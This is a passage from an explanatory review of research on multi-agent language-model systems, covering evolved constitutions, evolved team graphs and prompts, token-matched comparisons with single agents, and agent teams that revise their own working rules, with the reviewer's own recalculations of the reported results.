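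The evolved constitution for the grid has the same seven rules as the earlier one, in nearly the same words. Niranjani and colleagues describe their searches as starting from a blank constitution, but a fresh search would hardly arrive at such a close match, so they probably reused the earlier winner. That would make this result more useful, because it shows that the rules also worked on ten other layouts and in a game where messages were free. (Agents could now send a message and take a physical action on the same turn.)

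One of the rules, "Deposit First", does not fit the new game. It forbids an agent with a needed resource from moving, but the agents' instructions tell them to carry resources to the building site before depositing them. An agent that obeyed the rule literally would pick up some needed wood and never move again. Since the groups did so well, either the program accepted deposits from anywhere or the agents ignored the ban on moving when it made no sense.

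The rules bred for the other two games undermine the case for less communication. In the trading game, where sending a message did not use up a trader's action, one evolved rule has every trader broadcast its needs and surpluses every round. In the public goods game, where players had to contribute every round whatever else they did, an evolved rule has each player announce "I will contribute 10". Kumar and colleagues seem to have found only that agents should not use scarce turns to send messages, not that less communication is better in general.

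The trading rules also show how a badly chosen score can shape a norm. In that game, $C$ is the share of proposals that were deceptive or rejected, so rejecting a bad offer counts against the group as much as making a dishonest one. Under one evolved rule, traders reject a proposal only if they lack the goods to fulfil it. An agent following this rule would accept even a terrible trade if it had the goods.

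### When the payoffs change

In this public goods game, each of the six players receives 10 tokens per round and can contribute any number of them. The program multiplies the pool by $m$, and only the surviving players share it. Every ten rounds, the Overseer removes the player with the least wealth. A player can also spend tokens to punish another player, who loses three tokens for each one spent.

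The search evolved its constitution at $m$ = 1.5, where a group does best if everyone contributes everything. The constitution has three rules: contribute 10 tokens every round, spend one token to punish a player who contributed less (at most one per round), and announce your intention to contribute. Niranjani and colleagues then applied it unchanged at $m$ = 1.0 and $m$ = 0.75. At 0.75, every contributed token loses a quarter of its value, so the group does best if nobody contributes.

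In $S$, productivity is the players' average wealth divided by what they would have earned by contributing fully throughout the game, which is $10m$ tokens each per round. This benchmark falls with the multiplier $m$. If players average 7.5 tokens per round, productivity is 0.5 when $m$ = 1.5 and 1 when $m$ = 0.75.

The average also seems to include the players who die. The six players live for 10, 20, 30, 40, 40 and 40 rounds, an average of 30 out of 40, so full contribution gives a productivity of 0.75. That matches the 0.750 in many of the runs with evolved rules. The two columns after the multiplier show what a group would score under two simple policies without punishment, and the remaining columns show the groups' actual scores.

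| $m$ | $S$ if all contribute everything | $S$ if nobody contributes | No rules | Voted rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.475 | 0.350 | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| 1.0 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.475 | 0.600 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

At 0.75, the evolved rules fell from first place to last, behind even groups with no rules. The agents kept putting their tokens into a pool that lost a quarter of them, because the constitution required it and made no exception.

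Their score stayed at about 0.475 because the benchmark it is measured against shrank. Each surviving player earned only about half as many tokens per round at 0.75 as at 1.5, but someone who monitored $S$ under the evolved rules alone would not have noticed the loss.

Niranjani and colleagues conclude that voting reaches a lower peak but gains "structural responsiveness", because agents who see the multiplier propose rules that suit it. They do not report how much the agents contributed, but readers can calculate this from the scores of individual runs.

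Let $X$ be the number of tokens a group contributes over the game and $T$ the number it spends on punishment. The players receive 1,800 tokens in all. Each contributed token changes the group's wealth by $m - 1$, and each punishment token removes four, one from the punisher and three from the target. With total wealth $W$,

$$W = 1800 + (m-1)X - 4T, \qquad P = \frac{W}{2400\,m}, \qquad C = \frac{T}{2400}$$

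$C$, $T$ and $X$ can be calculated from the published $S$ and $P$. Niranjani and colleagues list $C$ as zero in every public goods run, but it can't be exactly zero in all of them. One group without rules had a productivity of 0.434, which would give a score of 0.317 without punishment, but it scored 0.310. The method can be checked at a multiplier of 1.0, where contributions leave total wealth unchanged and only punishment can reduce it. At that multiplier, the punishment calculated from the scores accounts almost exactly for the missing wealth, both in groups without rules and in voting groups.

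| Groups | Tokens contributed, $m$ = 1.5 | Tokens contributed, $m$ = 0.75 | Punishment tokens per game, $m$ = 1.5 | Punishment tokens per game, $m$ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | about 12% | about 1% | about 45 | about 70 |
| Voted rules | about 35% | about 35% | about 30 | about 15 |
| Evolved rules | about 98% | about 98% | almost none | almost none |

These estimates don't support the claim that voted rules tracked the payoffs. Voting groups contributed about a third of their tokens whether the pool made money or lost it. Only the groups with no rules responded to the multiplier. Voting groups still did better than groups with no rules when the multiplier was 0.75, but only because they punished one another much less.

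The voted rules that Niranjani and colleagues report may explain why contributions did not fall. At 1.5, seven of the ten voting groups adopted some kind of minimum contribution. If the groups at 0.75 did the same, their rules had a milder form of the evolved constitution's flaw.

### The punishment rule

The search produced a rule for the public goods game that agents should pay to punish one another, but none of the 30 voting groups proposed one. Niranjani and colleagues consider this their strongest qualitative finding and think it explains much of the difference in performance. They also think that self-governing groups are reluctant to make rules that punish their own members.

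The first of these claims is doubtful because groups with the evolved punishment rule hardly ever used it. The threat of punishment may have been enough to make agents contribute. But their constitution also told every agent to contribute 10 tokens, and language models tend to follow instructions. If the agents would have contributed anyway, the punishment rule had no effect on the score. Niranjani and colleagues don't report a run without the rule, which would test this.

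The groups that punished most had no rule about punishment. They punished most heavily at a multiplier of 0.75, where almost nobody contributed and there was no cooperation to defend. Agents seem to have punished mainly to make their rivals poorer, since the Overseer removes the poorest player and an agent could spend one token to make a rival lose three.

People in public goods games typically start by contributing about half of what they have and then contribute less over time, and punishment can halt this decline. Language models may not show the decline. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested models of six sizes from the Qwen 2.5 family and found that their contributions stayed level or rose over ten rounds. The agents without rules in Niranjani's experiment contributed less than was best for the pool, but punishment might not have helped them.

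Voting groups adopted some kind of penalty in 29 of the 30 runs, such as a smaller share of resources for members who contributed too little. The failure seems to have been in enforcement. The groups wrote as though the program would collect the fines, which it could not do. One group, for example, ruled that any shortfall would be "automatically adjusted". Only the ten groups in the public goods game had an action designed for punishment. On the grid, the nearest equivalents were attack and theft, and the traders had no equivalent.

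*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides some independent evidence. Seven agents played a public goods game for 15 rounds, choosing in each round between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B chose the group with sanctions more than 97% of the time. Once there, they showed little inclination to punish, with at most six punishments for every hundred rewards, whereas people in the original experiment punished more often than they rewarded. The models' choice of group may not show a preference for sanctions, however, because members of that group received 20 extra tokens per round to spend on sanctions or keep.

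### Whether the search discovered punishment

Niranjani and colleagues write that evolution "reliably discovers" costly punishment, but they print one evolved constitution for the public goods game, which is weak evidence for "reliably". The word "discovers" is also a problem because of what they told the rewriting model.

Its instructions explain that keeping one's tokens is best for the individual and that full contribution is best for the group. They also list the punishment action with its price and give the formula for $S$. A second prompt, for judging candidate rules, asks whether the rules help to resist free riding and use punishment strategically. The prompt for the voting agents contains none of this and asks them to consider why agents are dying and whether the rules balance survival with productivity. The voting agents knew about punishment from the game's instructions, but nobody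 suggested it as a subject for a rule.

Public goods experiments with punishment are among the best-known results in behavioural economics, and the rewriting model's training data presumably described them many times. Given a description of the game and a hint about free riders, the model could probably have written "punish anyone who contributes less than 10" on its first attempt. A simple test would be to give it the same instructions a hundred times without any search and count how often the rule appears. If the rule appears in most of the answers, the search added very little. The comparison with the voting agents would also be fairer if they received the same hint.

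The same doubt applies less strongly to "Deposit First". That rule appeared only at iteration 23 and is not in Claude's constitution, although Claude's first rule is to put gathering and depositing above everything else. Testing seems to have contributed more on the grid, where good play depends on details of the simulation that textbooks don't cover.

### Combining the two methods

Niranjani and colleagues propose a hybrid but did not test it. A designer would breed a constitution offline, and the agents would then amend it by vote as conditions change. This would combine the precise commands of bred rules with the adaptability of voting.

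The estimates above cast some doubt on the second half of the proposal. The voting groups contributed as much when the pool lost money as when it made money, so it is far from clear that they would repeal "contribute 10 tokens" when they should. They might do better with a debate before each vote or a summary of what the pool had earned them. Groups of six identical models may also be unusually bad at noticing one another's mistakes.

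A designer could also breed the rules under more than one set of payoffs, much as Floreano and Keller describe scoring robots in several environments. At all three multipliers, a rule to contribute everything when the multiplier is above 1 and nothing otherwise would reach the higher of the two simple-policy scores (0.475, 0.475 and 0.600). The search gave such a rule no advantage because it scored candidates at only one multiplier. Niranjani and colleagues set up a version of the search that scores each candidate in all three of their games, but none of the 180 runs they report uses a constitution bred that way.

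## Evolving prompts together with who talks to whom

The evolved constitutions gave every agent the same rules, but most working procedures give each member a different job and specify whose output it receives. Since 2024, researchers have tried to evolve this division of labour, at first by turning one agent into several specialists and later by evolving the agents' prompts together with the links between them. The resulting teams usually score higher than a single answer from the same model. It is much less clear whether they beat the same model working alone with the same number of tokens.

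### A team as a graph and a list of prompts

To search over teams, a program needs to store each team in a form it can copy and change. One way is to store a prompt for each role and a graph with an arrow from each role to the roles that receive its output.

Adding a reviewer, who decides whether a fix is good enough to release, brings the fault-repair team to four agents. Each agent could send its output to any of the other three, so there are 4 × 3 = 12 possible links. Each link is either present or absent, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 graphs. If loops are not allowed, 543 of these remain. With ten candidate prompts for each role, there would still be 543 × 10,000 possible teams, or about 5.4 million.

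The search moves through this space by mutation, which alters one team, and recombination, which builds a new team from parts of two others.

| Team | Links | Tester's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Parent A | Reader → repairer → tester → reviewer | Run the existing tests |
| Mutated copy of A | The same, plus reader → reviewer | Run the existing tests |
| Parent B | Reader → repairer, tester and reviewer; repairer → tester; tester → reviewer | Write a test that reproduces the reported fault |
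| Child of A and B | Reader → repairer and tester; repairer → tester; tester → reviewer | Write a test that reproduces the reported fault |

Recombination can move a prompt and its links together. Here, the child is parent A with B's tester, including its prompt and links, instead of A's own. Neither the prompt nor the link would have helped A by itself, because the new prompt requires the tester to reproduce a fault from a report that only the new link delivers, and without that prompt the tester has no instructions for using the report. The robots that signalled poison were stuck for a similar reason.

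### Turning one agent into several

*EvoAgent* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2024) varies the agents but not the links between them. It starts with one agent, which answers the user's request, such as planning a three-day trip to Myrtle Beach for $1,400 with pet-friendly accommodation. A language model uses the answer to identify skills that need work and describes new agents that differ from the original, such as specialists in accommodation and transport. It then discards unsuitable candidates, in this case a hotel agent that duplicates the accommodation agent. Each remaining specialist writes its own plan, and the model merges these with the previous plan.

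With GPT-4 and three added specialists, accuracy on logic puzzles rose from 60.5% to 77%. The share of travel plans that passed every check rose from 2.2% to 7.2%.

Selection plays little part in this method, despite its name. The quality check tests whether a new agent both resembles its parent and differs from it, but not how well the agent performs. In the main experiments, each round added one specialist, and Yuan and colleagues report identical travel-planning results in that setting with and without the check. The gain came from a model that wrote useful specialists and merged their answers. Each new request starts again from the original agent.

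Some of the gain might come from making several attempts. To test this, Yuan and colleagues had the original agent write three plans and combine them. Averaged over GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, this scored 61.4% on common-sense constraints and 10.7% on the user's requirements, compared with 68.9% and 14.0% with specialists. But an agent that rewrote its own prompt three times scored 13.8% on the user's requirements, so the specialists added almost nothing on that measure.

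### How TCP-MCP searches

*TCP-MCP* (Xuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) evolves prompts and communication graphs together, scoring and copying whole teams. Every agent runs on DeepSeek-V3.2. A mutation adds or removes a link or an agent, or gives an agent a new role, in which case a language model writes it a new prompt. Recombination transplants part of one graph into another, including the agents' prompts. The program rejects any change that creates a loop, so a tester can never send a failed fix back to the repairer, even though most programmers work that way.

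Each search starts with 16 varied teams and keeps eight per generation. Before breeding begins, the program uses the 16 teams to probe the search space. It gives each team $M$ the score

$$S(M) = \frac{A^k}{(C/T_0)^{\gamma}\,\bar{K}^{\,\beta}}$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the number of tokens used, $\bar{K}$ grows with the number of agents and links, and the other symbols are constants. It then calculates the rank correlation between the teams' scores and their distance from the best team, meaning how much their graphs and prompts differ from it. A negative correlation suggests that teams similar to the best one also do well. The program uses the result to adjust how it recombines teams early in the search.

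Sixteen teams are too few to estimate the correlation reliably. The best team is also one of the 16, at distance zero from itself, which gives an expected correlation of about −0.18 even if score and distance are otherwise unrelated. Xuan and colleagues did not run a search without the probe, so the probe's value is unknown.

After the probe, the program stops combining everything into one number. It pursues three objectives: high accuracy, few tokens, and a small total of agents and links. One team *dominates* another if it is at least as good on all three and better on at least one. The teams that no other team dominates form the *Pareto front*, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Here are three invented teams:

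| Team | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Agents plus links |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 9,000 | 9 |
| Y | 85% | 3,000 | 3 |
| Z | 84% | 5,000 | 5 |

Y dominates Z, so Z drops out. X and Y are both on the front, because X is more accurate while Y is simpler and uses fewer tokens. The designer can decide after the search whether five points of accuracy are worth three times the tokens. In the opening example, passing tests and intact security checks could likewise be separate objectives, so the designer would not need to decide in advance how to weigh them against each other.

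A front can also preserve useless teams, since the cheapest team stays on it even if it gets nearly every question wrong. Xuan and colleagues therefore rank all teams whose accuracy is within a fixed margin of the best above all other teams. They also reserve places for more complex teams, because preliminary runs without this quota could collapse to one or two agents. They treat the collapse as a fault in the search, but it may equally have happened because extra agents added little. Even with the quota, the teams they chose had three agents for two of the benchmarks and two agents for the third.

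The program monitors accuracy, cost, variety and the front's *hypervolume*, which measures how much of the space of possible trade-offs the front dominates. When progress stalls or variety falls, the program raises the probability of drastic mutations, such as rearranging a team into a chain or a star.

Xuan and colleagues chose their teams at generation 21, saying that the front had stabilised by then. That is true of two benchmarks, but on MMLU-Pro the hypervolume rose from 0.370 to 0.504 in the first ten generations and to 0.610 in the next ten, so the MMLU-Pro search may have stopped too early.

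### Accuracy and its price in tokens

The benchmarks were MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), MMLU-Pro (a harder version) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The search used 40 to 100 questions from each, and the final test used held-out questions. The table gives accuracy, with total tokens for the final test in brackets.

| Method | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
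| One direct answer | 84.10% (3M) | 54.36% (3M) | 95.78% (0.2M) |
| One answer with detailed reasoning | 87.49% (5M) | 79.74% (11M) | 94.18% (0.5M) |
| Self-consistency | 90.36% (12M) | 76.12% (46M) | 96.05% (2M) |
| G-Designer | 87.90% (28M) | 79.32% (33M) | 95.81% (4M) |
| Random graph | 90.40% (255M) | 82.59% (331M) | 95.81% (15M) |
| Debate | 90.84% (404M) | 83.67% (553M) | 95.48% (25M) |
| TCP-MCP | 89.96% (88M) | 82.66% (97M) | 96.61% (6M) |

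In self-consistency, one model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is chosen. TCP-MCP beat G-Designer, an earlier program that designs the graph, on all three benchmarks, but used more tokens. It also beat three well-known hand-designed frameworks, AutoGen, ChatDev and MetaGPT, which scored between 56% and 62% on MMLU-Pro.

TCP-MCP compares less favourably with self-consistency. On MMLU, self-consistency was more accurate and used a seventh of the tokens. On GSM8K, TCP-MCP's lead of 0.56 points amounts to about seven questions out of 1,240. TCP-MCP clearly beats every single-agent method only on MMLU-Pro, where the best of those methods used a ninth as many tokens. A vote over eight or nine of that method's more detailed answers would have used about as many tokens as TCP-MCP, but Xuan and colleagues did not test one.

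TCP-MCP reportedly uses up to 5.69 times fewer tokens than debate systems, in which agents answer, read one another's answers and revise their own. This figure comes from MMLU-Pro, where debate scored one point higher, and it excludes the search for the team, which used 486 million tokens. With the 97 million used in the final test, the total is 583 million, more than the 553 million that debate used without any search. At these rates, the team would have to answer about 12,800 questions to save as many tokens as the search used. The three searches together used 965 million tokens and took 55 hours.

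### One agent with the same budget

If $K$ agents debate for $T$ rounds and each reads the others' latest messages, the debate uses as many tokens as

$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

separate answers from one agent. Here $r$ is the share of a single answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, derives this formula as part of a method for fair comparisons. With five agents, two rounds and $r$ = 0.5, the debate costs as much as 20 separate answers, so comparing it with one answer says little about the value of talking.

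Comparing a multi-agent system only with a single answer can be misleading, as results from a debate experiment by Choi and colleagues (2025), reanalysed by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, show. Across 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a majority vote among the same five agents before the debate 74.7%. In an audit of nine studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 cases where a multi-agent system beat a single answer and the study also reported a baseline with several samples. In 53 of them, the multi-agent system did not beat the sampled baseline.

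*PACE* also sets rules for comparisons with unequal token budgets. If independent answers match or beat the team without using more tokens, communication produced no gain. The team demonstrates a gain only if it beats a baseline that used at least as many tokens. By these rules, TCP-MCP gained nothing from communication on MMLU, and its results on the other two benchmarks are inconclusive.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) reports a more direct test. One agent and five kinds of team had the same limit on thinking tokens, which exclude prompts and final answers. Answering each question required several facts in succession. The table shows average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions for the single agent and two of the teams. In the sequential team, agents work through planned steps and pass messages forward.

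| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

Tran and Kiela discount the smallest budget because it is too small for useful reasoning. At the largest budget, debate had almost caught up with the single agent, so "matches or beats" is a fairer summary than "outperform", the word in their title.

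They also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ everything a single agent can read, and $M$ the messages that agents write on the basis of $C$. By a standard theorem, the data processing inequality,

$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages can lose information about the answer but can't add any. The theorem assumes an ideal reader, however. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, who proves a related result, points out that a real model can improve by computing more on the same text, and communication is one way to spend that computation.

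Tran and Kiela found one situation in which the sequential team did better than the single agent, when they replaced 70% of the tokens in the context with random ones. Working in steps may have helped the team filter out the random tokens. When they replaced 30%, the single agent was still ahead. They did not test agents with tools.

Very long tasks may be another exception, since a single agent has to work with a growing record of what it has done. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a system that completed a million-step task without error by splitting it into single steps.

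Communication should also help when agents hold different evidence, but only if they use it well. In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiments, each agent saw only part of the evidence for a four-way choice. Agents that debated did worse than chance and worse than agents that received messages with mismatched content.

In *EvoMAS*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for evolved teams. Their search also chooses each agent's tools and underlying model, and they tested it on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software faults.

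| Model | Method | Tokens | Faults fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | One agent in a loop | 29M | 33.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best of 10 attempts | 40M | 37.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EvoMAS | 29M | 42.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | One agent in a loop | 31M | 71.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | EvoMAS | 31M | 79.1% |

In the rows for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the newer Claude 4 Sonnet designed the teams, which may account for some of the lead. This can't explain the last two rows, where Claude 4.5 Sonnet both designed the teams and ran the agents. But Hu and colleagues report no best-of-10 result for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, best-of-10 recovered nearly half of the lead over the loop. EvoMAS also stores what worked on earlier faults, which the looping agent could not do. Even so, these results make it hard to argue that evolved teams benefit only from extra tokens, at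 least in software work.

### Links, prompts or selection

Xuan and colleagues ran four more searches on each benchmark, changing one part of TCP-MCP each time. The figures are percentage-point changes in accuracy.

| Change to the search | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | −1.73 | −0.18 | −0.64 |
| No recombination | −2.26 | −2.51 | −0.97 |
| No mutation | −2.59 | −1.20 | −0.32 |
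| Prompts first, then links | −2.48 | −0.36 | −0.35 |

The last row tests most directly whether prompts and links should evolve together. There, the program evolved prompts for 11 generations with a fixed graph, then links for ten generations with fixed prompts. But every figure comes from a single search. When Xuan and colleagues tested their chosen teams again, accuracy fell by 0.86 points on MMLU, 0.33 on MMLU-Pro and 0.21 on GSM8K. The losses from separating prompts and links on MMLU-Pro and GSM8K are hardly larger than these drops, and a fresh search would probably vary more than a fresh test. The loss without recombination on MMLU-Pro is more convincing, and it fits the idea that a prompt and its links need to move together.

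No search evolved only the prompts or only the links, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from each. Teams with random links were about as accurate as TCP-MCP on MMLU and MMLU-Pro but used around three times as many tokens. This suggests that the evolved links mainly saved tokens, although the random teams also differed in their prompts.

In EvoMAS, half of the mutations for reasoning tasks changed prompts and about a fifth changed links. For tasks that required breaking a problem into parts, the share that changed links rose to 42%. These figures count all the changes the rewriting model made, whether or not they raised the score.

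Neither experiment had a neutral control, which for TCP-MCP would mean keeping eight teams at random in each generation. A control is particularly important here because so much of the design was in place before the search began. TCP-MCP draws its roles from a pool that includes a "Trap Detector" and an "Option Verifier", which are clearly suited to multiple-choice exams. EvoMAS starts with human-designed teams. On a set of reasoning problems, it scored 47.6% after five steps from these teams, but only 33.5% when it started from an empty pool.

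Evidence that the evolved teams work on other tasks is limited. A team evolved on MMLU scored 1.54 points lower on MMLU-Pro than the team evolved on MMLU-Pro, and the reverse transfer lowered the score by 1.20 points. But these are two versions of the same kind of exam, and Xuan and colleagues report no transfer between either of them and GSM8K. In a harder test, with GPT-4 in place of DeepSeek-V3.2, the graph evolved for MMLU-Pro reached 78.63%, compared with 69.88% for self-consistency, so at least some of what the search found was not specific to one model.

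## Agent teams that revise their own working rules

TCP-MCP and EvoMAS improve teams by scoring many competing teams and copying the best. An engineer with a single failing team would more likely read its transcripts, work out what went wrong and change the instructions. This is called directed revision, and in 2026 three groups of researchers had language models do it. Their teams improved on long and difficult tasks, and the changes came with stated reasons. However, the systems usually keep a change without first testing whether it helps.

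### Procedures that people wrote in advance

MetaGPT, a 2023 framework, copied the standard operating procedure of a software company. A product manager agent wrote the requirements, an architect agent turned them into a design, and an engineer agent wrote the code. The designers fixed these roles in advance, so a team that mishandled the same handoff on every task had no way to correct it.

A team that follows a hand-written procedure can also do worse than a single agent. *Evolve as a Team* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the approach of MetaGPT and similar systems to a planner, a developer and a reviewer. This team completed 40.8% of a set of tasks that involved changing Ansible, an open-source program for managing computers, while a single agent completed 44.7%. The hand-designed team did worse than the single agent on six of the paper's nine sets of tasks.

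Hao and colleagues then let the teams revise their own rules with a system called Meta-Team. *EvoTeam* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a second system, which keeps a library of teams with separate rules. In *Evolving Agent Teams* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a supervisor agent studies each team's run and designs the next team.

| | Meta-Team | EvoTeam | Evolving Agent Teams |
|---|---|---|---|
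| Stored text | Each agent's lessons and skills, notes on team-mates, and the team's shared rules and list of members | A library of teams, each with its own candidate members and handoff rules; skills that agents keep in every team | Findings, code and reports from all past teams, and the supervisor's reasons for each redesign |
| Who can change it | Each agent edits its own lessons, pairs that communicated edit their notes, and a chairman edits the shared rules | Three reviewing models, one each for teams, rules and skills | The supervisor designs teams; members add findings |
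| What triggers a change | The end of each task, with the verdict and an error diagnosis | The end of each task; retiring a rule requires repeated evidence | The end of a team's run, or a timer |
| What is lost | Text that a new edit replaces | Retired rules, and new teams judged not to be reusable | The old team's organisation, but not its records |

EvoTeam's rules are the most detailed. Each one names a sender and a recipient, when it applies, the information and evidence the message must contain, and what to do if the recipient can't verify it. The rules are soft guidance. For each handoff, the sender chooses at most one rule and writes the message freely if none fits.

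One such rule covers software changes that affect several components. The verifier must receive a list of the interfaces and a summary of the changes, and it must report which tests it ran. It must not conclude that a program works just because it compiles. The team with this rule later succeeded at three test tasks from different benchmarks: an escrow feature, a shop's clearance promotion and a repair after a library update. However, Cao, He and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations.

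### A recommendation that three teams missed

*Evolving Agent Teams* gives the fullest history of a rule. The agents were writing a GPU kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip, for part of the DeepSeek-V3 language model. The kernel was scored on its speed relative to FlashInfer, an expert-written library, excluding the library's planning step. The most promising designs used WGMMA, a fast but hard-to-use instruction for multiplying matrices on Nvidia's H100 chip.

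The third, fourth and fifth teams each tried to use WGMMA for one of the kernel's two matrix products, and all failed for the same reason. The fourth team recommended another approach, which keeps one of the inputs in the chip's registers. But it put this advice in its own report instead of the teams' shared notes, and the next three teams ignored it. The sixth team had an agent that worked only on this matrix product. When that agent failed, the record described the approach as a confirmed dead end.

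The supervisor concluded that the teams were recording individual facts but losing recommendations. It gave the eighth team a "Knowledge Integrator", an agent that combined the findings of all earlier teams in one document, and required every future team to read it. The eighth team then made the register version work in an isolated test, and the ninth built it into the kernel. Speed rose only from 0.50 to 0.51 of FlashInfer's during the eighth team's run, but further tuning of the new design raised it by 32%.

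Cao, Mao and colleagues did not repeat the run without the document, so the eighth team might have succeeded simply by trying again. A wrong lesson in a shared file, like the false dead end, can also discourage every later team from trying something that would have worked. Elsewhere, the supervisor invented a "Fresh-Eyes Agent" that could help by retrying approaches earlier teams have dismissed.

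Written instructions were not always enough. The supervisor had let the fifth team's agent create a pair of agents to work in parallel, but it never did. For the sixth team, the supervisor assigned the parallel work itself. One agent failed at the matrix product, but the other raised the kernel's speed from 0.34 to 0.49. An earlier team had a "Disciplinarian" that blocked any code that did not use WGMMA, because the first agent had given up on WGMMA when it became difficult.

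### Who should look for the cause

A supervisor that reads an entire long record can miss things, so Meta-Team has each agent review its own part and question the others.

One task in GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and file reading, was to find which book in a spreadsheet someone had read most slowly, in words per day. One agent calculated the reading times and another searched the web for the word counts. For lesser-known books, the searcher found only estimates, which it passed on without saying they were estimates. The estimate for the correct answer, *Out of the Silent Planet*, was too high, so the planner chose another book.

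After the task, the system told the agents the correct answer. The planner noticed that this book should have had the lowest reading speed, asked the searcher about its suspiciously high word count, and learned that the count was an estimate. Acting as chairman, the planner then added a rule to the shared constitution that requires agents to label any value they look up with its source and their confidence in it, and to recheck low-confidence values before using them in an important calculation.

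An agent can ignore a rule, so Hao and colleagues overstate their case when they write that this failure "cannot recur". They do not describe a later task in which agents used the rule. The diagnosis also depended on knowing the correct answer, which a team doing real work would not have.

They offer a simple model of why a discussion should find more causes than a single reader. Let agent $i$'s record have length $\ell_i$ and contain $s_i$ clues about the failure, with $S$ clues of this kind in total. Another $B$ clues become visible only when someone compares the records of different agents. A reader of a record of length $\ell$ notices a share $\rho(\ell)$ of the clues in it, and this share falls as the record gets longer. If $L$ is the length of all the records together, the expected numbers of clues found are

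$$V_{\text{one reader}} = \rho(L)\,(S+B)$$

$$V_{\text{separate}} = \sum_i \rho(\ell_i)\,s_i$$

$$V_{\text{discussion}} = \sum_i \rho(\ell_i)\,s_i + \rho(\ell^*)\,B$$

where $\ell^*$ is the length of the longest agent's record plus a short summary from a team-mate.

Suppose the agents' records contain 18 clues, 12 that each appear within a single record and 6 that appear only when records are compared, and that a reader of one agent's record notices 80% of the clues in it. Separate readers find 9.6 clues, or 14.4 if they discuss what they read. A single reader of all the records finds 12.6 if the records are short enough for it to notice 70% of the clues, but only 7.2 if they are so long that it notices 40%. Separate readers do worse than the single reader on short records and better on long ones, and discussion does best in both cases.

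The last result assumes, generously, that short summaries make it possible to find all six clues between agents. If the summaries mention only two of them, the discussion yields 11.2 clues, fewer than a single reader finds in a short record.

Hao and colleagues also tested the three approaches on 220 failed runs in which people had identified the decisive mistake. The first two approaches swapped ranks, as predicted, when records reached around 128,000 tokens. The discussion did best on both shorter and longer records. However, it used more rounds of analysis, and its voting rule gives extra weight to agents that produce evidence against a "global verdict". If this verdict came from the single reader, the discussion could build on that reader's answer.

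### Gains from rules and gains from skills

Both Meta-Team and EvoTeam learned from about 20 tasks of each kind. The researchers then froze the text and tested the teams on other tasks. The table gives average scores out of 100. Hao and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on nine sets of tasks, mostly in programming, while Cao, He and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Luna on six. In the last column, each system learned from all kinds of task in one shuffled sequence.

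| Method | Hao and colleagues | Cao, He and colleagues, tasks kept separate | Cao, He and colleagues, tasks mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 56.8 | 47.1 | – |
| Hand-designed team, no revision | 56.1 | 52.1 | – |
| AgentSquare (search by score) | 50.9 | 47.7 | – |
| ReCreate (revision) | 54.8 | 47.9 | 49.4 |
| Meta-Team | 62.7 | 58.3 | 55.6 |
| EvoTeam | – | 58.9 | 59.6 |

Meta-Team scored 6.6 points higher than the unrevised team in its designers' own tests, and 6.2 points higher in tests that the designers of a rival system ran with another model. This is good evidence that the revisions help, because the two teams in each comparison used the same model on the same test tasks. The improvement was not statistically significant on three of Hao and colleagues' nine sets.

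Hao and colleagues also removed parts of Meta-Team. The table shows the percentage of Ansible tasks completed and the average score for research reports.

| Version | Ansible | Research reports |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 40.8 | 49.5 |
| One model reviews the whole record | 49.8 | 52.9 |
| Separate reviews, no discussion | 44.5 | 51.0 |
| Full Meta-Team | 53.9 | 55.8 |
| Without revising individual agents | 48.5 | 47.9 |
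| Without the notes between pairs | 50.7 | 54.4 |
| Without revising the team | 51.9 | 52.1 |

A single reviewer achieved 9.0 of the 13.1 points gained on Ansible and 3.4 of the 6.3 gained on research reports. So most of the gain on Ansible, and about half of the gain on research reports, did not require discussion.

The individual agents' lessons and skills contributed most. Without them, the revised team wrote slightly worse reports than the original team. The notes between pairs, which come closest to communication rules, seem to have helped on Ansible but not on research reports. When Hao and colleagues repeated the whole process three times, the full system averaged 53.7 on reports, compared with 54.4 without these notes.

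EvoTeam provides stronger evidence that communication rules help. Cao, He and colleagues removed its handoff rules but kept its teams. When EvoTeam had learned from mixed tasks, removing the rules lowered its score from 77 to 67 on GAIA and from 67.1 to 58.3 on LOCA-Bench, a set of office tasks such as sending the right emails to the right students. The lower scores equal Meta-Team's, so the rules account for all of EvoTeam's lead on these two benchmarks. But on a set of refactoring tasks, removing the rules raised the score slightly, from 65.7 to 66.4.

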